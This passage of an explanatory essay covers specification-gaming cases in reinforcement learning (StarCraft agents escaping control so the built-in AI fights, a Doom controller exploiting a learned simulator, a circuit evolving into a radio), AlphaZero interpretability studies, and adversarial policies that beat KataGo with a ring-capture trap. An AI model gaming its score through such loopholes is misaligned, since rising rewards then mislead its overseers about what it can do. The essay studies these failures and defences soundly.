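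For four of the tasks, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with a randomly initialized one and continued training on the new task. For object counting, they froze the policy and trained only a small classifier on the network's memory state, to measure what information it already contained.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
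| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it had to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Surround a fixed cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

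The shelter result is the most informative. The agents had built forts in millions of games, but this gave them no advantage in building a shelter around a cylinder. Unlike in the game, they had to screen an object instead of themselves, and they could not use existing walls because the cylinder stood away from the edges of an empty room. Still, a person who had learned to block lines of sight with boxes would surely have had a head start.

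Baker and colleagues also tested networks saved at each of the six stages. On the two construction tasks, a network from the first stage, before any agent had learned to use a tool, did about as well as later ones, so the small advantage on the blueprint task probably did not come from building forts. Memory and navigation did improve with further training. On lock and return, each stage's network did better than the one before, and the last did 20 per cent better than the first. First-stage networks were much better at counting objects than all the baselines, but further training in hide-and-seek destroyed this ability.

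The researchers conjecture that the networks reused some general features of the input but not the skills, which were too entangled with the rest of the game. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the agents could build shelters precisely within the game but could not use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of new training. The differences between the methods were small and based on only three training runs for each task, or six for the blueprint task, so the ranking on any one task could change. But there was clearly no large benefit, which a general grasp of building should have produced.

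The agents coped better with changes inside the game. Without further training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually when a game had four to six hiders, three or four ramps, or more boxes than they had trained with. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the seekers faced unfamiliar conditions too. If both teams got worse by a similar amount, the hiders' reward could stay much the same.

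Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who was not involved, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work like this aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them animals' ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer tests indicate that these agents were much closer to fitting one niche. Baker told the magazine that the agents were very far from anything the team would consider intelligent.

### Exploits in StarCraft, Doom and a laboratory

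The hide-and-seek experiment combined a physics simulator, competing teams and a huge amount of training. Similar exploits have appeared in experiments that lacked one or more of these, which helps narrow down the cause.

In the StarCraft battles where agents learned to farm recharging shields, another group of agents learned to avoid fighting by running out of the area in which the research software controlled them. The game then handed their units to its built-in AI, which was fairly competent. The researcher Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that these agents earned no bonuses for intermediate steps. Their rewards went up during training, and the researchers assumed that they were learning to fight. The researchers later changed the boundary rules to prevent the exploit.

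*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) explains that the built-in AI also commands the opposing army, so it would then have been playing both sides. An even fight is an improvement for agents that can hardly fight at all. The environment offered a way to win that was easier to learn than combat. This flaw did not involve physics, and the goal of winning was sound. A rising score was no evidence of how well the agents could fight, because the fighting skill belonged to the built-in AI.

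In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent in a simulator that was a neural network. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a level of the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside these predictions. Its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100.

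In early experiments the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements did not work in Doom itself. The prediction network was reliable only for situations like those in the recordings, and the controller had moved into situations where the network's predictions were wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which made the errors easier to exploit.

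Ha and Schmidhuber could make the predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained controllers at several temperatures and then ran each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

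Random play in the real game scored 210, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the model almost always produced the likeliest next event, and the monsters never shot whatever the controller did, so this was not really a case of clever exploitation. Higher temperatures made the model's mistakes harder to exploit, and the best controller in the real game had a fairly low score in the model. At 1.30 the model became too difficult to learn from, and the real score fell again.

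The controller was a single linear layer, which Ha and Schmidhuber trained with an evolution strategy instead of reinforcement learning. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes an exploit that involved no neural network or simulator. It reports attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The researchers set the switches with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best designs over many generations, and measured each real circuit's output. They aimed for 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

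For any signal above 60 cycles per second, the score was

a + k · (f_min/f_max) · (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, k a constant, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The last part rewards the right frequency, and the ratio rewards a steady one. The term a rewards any output at all, including noise, because earlier attempts without it had got nowhere.

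Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals happened to be steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn a high score.

The researchers understood the radio better than they understood the successful oscillators. They could not work out exactly how the oscillators kept time, and a simulation of them failed to oscillate. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. Some of even these working circuits depended on uncontrolled conditions in the room, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

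These cases have little in common except a search that keeps whatever scores well and an environment with more ways to score than its designers knew about. Those two things are enough to produce exploits, so an exploit alone is poor evidence of general intelligence.

### How common is this?

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI. Their evidence is 26 anecdotes, 16 new and ten from public sources. They asked on social media and in their professional networks for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. They also approached researchers who had told them such stories before. The collection that inspired theirs, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, was compiled in a similar way, with its organisers choosing what they called the "greatest hits" from 90 submissions.

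This method can establish that something happened, and often how. Many of the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, and Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The collection also includes different methods that found much the same loophole. In one experiment, researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell over, and searched for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact. They thought zero contact was impossible, but the humanoid dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips. Years earlier, an evolutionary algorithm had found that a six-legged robot could travel upside down without using its feet.

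The collection can't show how often agents exploit flaws in their simulators, because nobody counted the agents that behaved as expected. The 26 cases would be 2.6 per cent of 1,000 training runs, but only 0.0026 per cent of a million. The true number of exploits is also unknown, because people don't send in stories about exploits that were dull or that they never noticed. The StarCraft researchers noticed theirs only when they watched the agents play. The selection could therefore make exploits seem either more or less common than they are.

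Other evidence on how often agents exploit such flaws is suggestive at best. OpenAI says in its summary that agents exploit their environments "quite often", but this is an experienced team's impression, not a count. Pan and colleagues counted cases, but only in settings with deliberately imperfect proxies. Bird and Layzell report how many runs produced working oscillators but not how many produced radios. To make a reliable estimate, researchers would have to choose a set of environments in advance, train many agents in them, and inspect every agent, including those whose scores look normal.

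## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: moves that experts could not explain

Go and chess leave little room for the kind of exploit that the hide-and-seek agents found. The rules are short and exact, and programs are rewarded for winning, which is what their designers want. When a program plays a move that baffles professionals and goes on to win, they can't attribute the win to a flawed score or a physics bug, so they have to ask why the move was good.

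DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul, losing only the fourth game (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games, and AlphaZero extended the same approach to chess and shogi.

### How the search chooses a move

A Go position often has more than 200 legal moves, so there are over a billion ways to play the next four. AlphaGo used two networks to decide which sequences of moves to examine. The policy network gave every legal move a probability, called its prior. The value network estimated who would win, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games by human experts and then from playing against different versions of itself. Its priors came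 from the human games, so a move's prior was roughly the probability that a strong human would play it.

Monte Carlo tree search combines the two networks. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The networks assess that position, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

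Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through this move, and P is the move's prior. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as more simulations take the move. When the time is up, the program plays the move that the most simulations took.

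The search can reach a move that a human would almost never play, as this example with invented numbers shows. Let c be 5 and N be 100,000. The usual move has had 60,000 visits, and other familiar moves have had the rest. An untried move starts with a Q of 0.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.5 | 60,000 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 0.153 |
| Unusual | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 |

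The unusual move's bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.16, which is just enough for the next simulation to try it. If the value network rates the new position at 0.4, the bonus halves but the total rises to 0.48, and the search keeps choosing the move as long as its ratings stay high. If the rating is −0.3, the total falls to −0.22, and the search won't try the move again until it has run about 3.3 million simulations through the position.

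So a low prior delays a move without ruling it out, but the delay can be so long that the search ends before trying the move. If the usual move had an average value of 0.5, the search would run about a million simulations before trying the unusual one.

### Move 37 and move 78

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some Go players thought that the person placing the stones had made a mistake. The policy network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there.

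Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, was watching in DeepMind's London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program well was explaining the moves. The colleague stopped short at this one, and the people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. According to a Go programming textbook from Manning, Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before replying, and the commentator Michael Redmond said the next day, "I still don't really understand the mechanics of it." Fan Hui, who by then was advising the AlphaGo team, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move worked with AlphaGo's earlier stones. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until he saw the move, which he called creative.

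According to Silver, Go players now consider the move a reasonable way to play. This is better evidence for the move than AlphaGo's win in that game, which is weak evidence because AlphaGo also won three games without playing any move as famous.

AlphaGo was ahead in game four when Lee played move 78, which many professionals called a "divine move". AlphaGo answered badly and lost. Aja Huang of the DeepMind team explained in June 2016 that the networks had not predicted the move and so had not guided the search to the right continuation. Huang said that after a repair, the program kept its lead in the same position. So Lee's move would not have won against the best replies, but it led to a position that AlphaGo handled poorly. The search is more likely to miss an unusual move by the opponent than one of AlphaGo's own, because positions further down the tree get fewer simulations. After 1,000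 visits to a position, the bonus for an untried reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 is 0.016, a tenth of what it is after 100,000 visits.

An engineer could correctly explain AlphaGo's move 37 by saying that it received the most visits in the search because its average value stayed high. Anyone with a log of the search could check this, but the explanation gives a Go player nothing to use in the next game. A player wants to know what the stone on the fifth line achieves and in what other positions a similar move would work. The log contains tens of thousands of lines of play and the value network's evaluation of each, but no reasons for those evaluations.

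### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero start with random parameters and learn only from self-play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the procedure for chess. The program runs 800 simulations for each move of a self-play game, and the network then trains on the recorded positions to lower the loss

−Σ πₐ ln pₐ + (z − v)²

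where pₐ is the prior for move a, πₐ is the share of visits that the search gave that move, v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result. Suppose the network gives a move a prior of 0.1, but the move turns out well in the search and gets 560 of the 800 visits. Training then pushes its prior up towards 0.7. After every 1,000 training steps, a newer network takes over the self-play games.

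It is fairly clear why this improves play. A search that looks ahead usually chooses better moves than the network does on its own, so the network has a slightly better player to imitate. The next search uses the improved network and is better again. The estimates of who is winning also improve, because the rules decide the result of every game. Knowledge of which final positions are won spreads backwards to earlier ones, as value does in a deep Q-network. Self-play can still leave gaps in a program's play, as attacks on a later Go program, KataGo, have shown.

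Human players learn joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that generations of players have refined. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero discovered these sequences during 40 days of training, and later stopped using some of them in favour of its own variations, which top players now study and use. The rediscovery suggests that the old sequences are natural answers to problems that any fairly good player meets.

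The sequences AlphaGo Zero dropped are not necessarily inferior, because a self-taught program can have a strong preference without a good reason. In the journal version of their study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero on chess four times with different random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two third moves that many players consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one of these moves prior probabilities of 89 and 86 per cent, and the other two gave the alternative 93 and 89 per cent. Anyone who had seen only one of the networks might have concluded that its preferred move was better.

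### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it might not represent chess using the concepts people use. McGrath and colleagues tested whether it does with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that researchers fit to predict something about the position, such as how safe the king is. If the probe predicts well on new positions, the layer contains that information in an accessible form. The researchers took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own. They fitted separate probes to every layer of the network at many stages of its training.

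For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the one million training steps, then improved quickly. The researchers also checked which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who was winning. Material (the pieces each side has) and control of space began to help predict that estimate after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility helped only after 8,000 steps, and became important from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books.

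Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between networks from different stages of training before seeing any of these results. The network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. He judged that the main advance between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. His reading of the games agreed with the measurements inside the network, which makes it less likely that the probes picked up something irrelevant.

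However, AlphaZero's choice of first moves changed in the opposite direction from that of human players. It began by treating all 20 possible first moves as equally good and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven equally likely ones. In recorded human games, the choice widened over five centuries from the equivalent of 1.3 first moves to 3.7.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it, and the probe may be detecting some other property that usually accompanies the concept. The probes were also less informative about the later layers. Accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, and for some concepts, including material, it fell in the later layers. When the researchers split the activity of those layers into components without looking for any particular concept, they could not explain most of the components.

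Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters. They could detect human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which are closer to the chosen move.

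### Looking ahead without a search

A network can play strong chess without tree search. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's assessments of moves, and it approached grandmaster level while processing each position only once. Stockfish used search to produce those assessments, so the network learned from search even though it did none when it played. Something in a single pass through the network must still replace that search, and it could be a large stock of rules of thumb or an internal form of looking ahead.

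*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see where on the board it stores information. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

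In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence the choice of the knight move, although no piece goes to h4 until two moves later. The researchers tested this with a method they call activation patching. They made a slightly altered board on which the best move was different, ran the network on both boards, copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one, and measured how much less likely the right move became.

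Across the puzzles, patching the destination of the player's second move in one middle layer lowered the odds of the right first move enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, no other square had nearly as large an effect. The researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the later destination to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of its numbers to zero lowered the odds enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 18 per cent or less. A probe on the trained network identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

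The patching results are stronger evidence than probes alone, because changing the stored information changed the move. But they come from difficult puzzles with a single best line, many involving sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines, which would be closer to a real search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

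Even a working look-ahead mechanism does not determine which move the network will choose. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activity of Leela's intermediate layers directly into its output stage to see which move it would have chosen at each depth. They collected 8,648 puzzles, nearly half of them forced checkmates, in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, though they were somewhat weaker.

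In 68 per cent of these cases, the network had replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play, which would be sensible in most games but not in these puzzles. When they altered the network's internal activity to counteract this preference, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles. In 97 per cent of them, the network's estimate of who was winning had been better for the right move than for the one it chose. In normal play, the tree search can use those estimates to correct the mistake.

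### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero does

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players might not have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that was stronger along the chosen line. For example, if two neurons have activations of 2 and 5 in the chosen line and 3 and 1 in a rejected one, only the second neuron is more active in the chosen line. The real calculation compares many positions and favours directions that involve few neurons.

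Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each candidate concept, they collected positions in which it appeared to guide the best line. They used these to train a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves there. They kept the concept only if the student then did better on new positions of the same kind than a student trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27 per cent of the rest, which the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games described no better than its activity on human games. "New" here refers only to this statistical comparison, so a grandmaster might still recognise the idea.

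Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts from puzzles, without being told what the concepts were. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
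| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the result is less certain than it appears from the totals. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with such mixed results the ordinary standard error across concepts would have to be at least 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to rule this out, but the study included such a comparison only for the student networks. The scores also measure only agreement with AlphaZero, because a puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move.

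The puzzles give an idea of what is unfamiliar. In one, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to start regrouping slowly on the other side of the board. In another, it moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreats the bishop. Several moves later, it can give up its queen for two lesser pieces, but only because that pawn has moved. A grandmaster described one idea from the same group as useful but "not natural". Players know each element of these plans, but they don't normally combine them in such positions.

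### What players have taken from the machines

Human Go has changed since 2016. Lanctot cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that the creative moves of superhuman programs have led people to play better. Players can improve by memorising a program's openings, by copying a type of move and seeing what happens, or by understanding why it works, and we can't tell which from better results alone. The grandmaster experiment comes closer to testing understanding, because the players had to find moves in positions they had not studied.

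Sometimes a program's discovery is easy to put into words. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals, partly by making bets many times larger than the pot. Strong players had associated such bets with bad play. Noam Brown, who led the project, told an interviewer that the professionals left the competition saying they would use more of these bets, and that the tactic has become much more common in high-stakes games since. Choosing the right hands for it still takes skill, but a player can remember the advice and try it immediately.

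The concept behind the retreating queen is much harder to explain. Schut and colleagues can locate it in the network, find positions that illustrate it and measure whether a student learns it. But their best description of it is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that even this is an oversimplification.

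## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that loses to a simple attack

AlphaGo lost a game to Lee because its networks had not predicted one unusual move, and DeepMind reported within months that it had fixed the problem. KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, has a weakness that even amateurs can see, and more than a year of retraining did not remove it.

David Wu published the open-source program KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play and combines a network with a tree search. Users set how many visits (simulations) the search makes for each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They estimate that without search, the version they used played like a weak professional, and that it became superhuman at about 128 visits. With 512 visits, its estimated rating was over 600 points above the best human's, which corresponds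 to winning about 97 games in 100 against that player.

### An opponent built to beat one program

Wang and colleagues set out to train an adversarial policy rather than a better Go player. Such a policy's only purpose is to make one particular opponent lose. The adversary trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. It could run KataGo's network on any position to get the moves KataGo preferred, but had no access to the weights.

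This access let the adversary's search take the opponent's replies from KataGo's network. AlphaZero's search predicts those replies with its own network, so it avoids traps that a good reply would refute. Suppose a trap wins (+1) unless the opponent plays the single saving move, in which case it loses (−1). Against a perfect opponent, the trap is worth −1. If KataGo's network plays the saving move only 5 per cent of the time, the trap is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the adversary will set it.

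Training the first adversary took only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game while it was ahead on points. KataGo lost under the scoring rules it had trained on and was set to use, although some people attributed its passing to politeness, since a human might pass in such a position and consider the game won. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

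They then repeated the training against the protected program and got a second adversary with a completely different strategy. Its training used about 14 per cent of KataGo's computation and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. The table gives its results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
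|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could easily be off by ten points. But KataGo still lost most of those games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

### The ring

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that cannot escape capture is called dead, and players usually leave it on the board because using moves to remove it seems pointless.

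The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its liberties, and captures the whole ring, which is often KataGo's largest group. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the few stones in the middle, which would give the ring room to live.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. In games like this, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

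Apart from this attack, the adversary plays Go badly. It plays poor opening moves and gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it loses heavily if the trap fails. A novice on the research team beat it. On KGS, an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ended up with roughly a beginner's rank. It was at some disadvantage there because it still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much. The results are therefore circular, with the adversary beating KataGo, KataGo beating professionals, and amateurs beating the adversary.

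### People can use the attack too

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

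Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when each used 100,000 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, lists ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable too. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to the opponent.

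Ordinary good play is far less effective against KataGo than the attack. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). But Shin started each game with two extra stones, a lead of 18.5 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Pelrine, using the attack, could win even after giving KataGo nine extra stones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Shin faced a newer and stronger version of KataGo.

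### Three attempts at a repair

The KataGo project tried adversarial training, adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won 5.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search and none when KataGo used a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained program. It won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. It had also become more specialised, as its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

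In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues report that one new adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate had fallen to 3 per cent. The researchers responded with another adversary, which made larger, longer rings and won 56 per cent of games against the May version at 65,536 visits.

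They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and an adversary group that had looked dead survives. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December version at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

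For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained the program until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved program. About a fifth of the program's games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its skill in normal play. The table compares the result with the two KataGo versions.

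| Program | Adversary's computation, relative to the program's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |

The program did learn to beat each adversary it had trained against. To check whether it had learned anything broader, the researchers trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. Trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program, the new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. So the rounds of training had given the program some protection, at least when it could search. They had also made it a weaker player, and the original KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of games.

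The rings in successive rounds differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. A person would hardly notice most of these differences and could defend the same way every time, by capturing the inner stones. The program seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring instead.

The third repair was to change the network's design. All the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, which process the board mainly by combining information from neighbouring points. Such a network may learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, in which distant points can influence each other directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained further against it then won 78 per cent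 of games at 65,536 visits.

This was a tough test for the transformer, which had received less than 3 per cent as much training as the original KataGo and used less than a quarter as much computation as the adversary. But even the original adversary, which plays like a beginner and had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. Another group's network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, was also more robust but still vulnerable.

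KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. The update log of its public training run announces a very strong new large network in April 2026 but doesn't mention cyclic groups. In the summer of 2026 the project released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That might help against the cyclic attack, but there seem to be no published tests of the attack on these networks.

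### What goes wrong inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but did not change the best move or the state of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

A layer of the network has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the intact ring and the broken one. Earlier layers showed no comparable effect. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original KataGo with an adversarially trained version on the same position. As a check, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

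The channels therefore respond to rings, but they may not be where the error starts. Other measurements showed the adversarially trained version diverging from the original at around layer 21. Nobody in this study altered the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network's planned moves. Without that test, the channels are only a place to start looking for the cause of the error.

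Wu hypothesizes that information about liberties passes from stone to stone through the network, which does not detect when the information has returned to where it started. The network might then count a ring's three liberties as six or nine and evaluate the ring as safe. This fits KataGo's overconfidence, but nobody has confirmed it. The hypothesis would also have to explain why the error persists when KataGo's input includes liberty counts, computed by ordinary code that Wu added because networks sometimes miscount. Convolution alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the transformer failed too, although a transformer could learn the same faulty way of counting.

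Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw. Rings are very rare in normal games, and KataGo's opponent in self-play is a copy with the same flaw, so neither side could exploit a ring if one appeared. Training would then do little to improve how the program judges rings. This would explain why so many separately trained programs share the flaw, but it, too, is still a conjecture.

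### Does the failure show a lack of understanding?

Overlooking a danger that a beginner could see doesn't prove that KataGo fails to understand Go, because the test was very one-sided. The adversary had a million games to find a weakness in an opponent that could not learn. Nobody can do that to a human professional, who would become suspicious after a loss or two. Professionals may well have blind spots that such a search would find. People certainly have them in other areas. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them.

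KataGo's search gives it an imperfect way to check its network's judgement, by playing out the moves. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries that train against deeper searches learn to set traps that take more moves to play out. The last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before it with ten million. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion.

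Even a search that large depends on the network to guide it. If the network gives a high probability that the ring is safe, the search tends to use few visits on moves that would rescue it, so the search shares some of the network's error.

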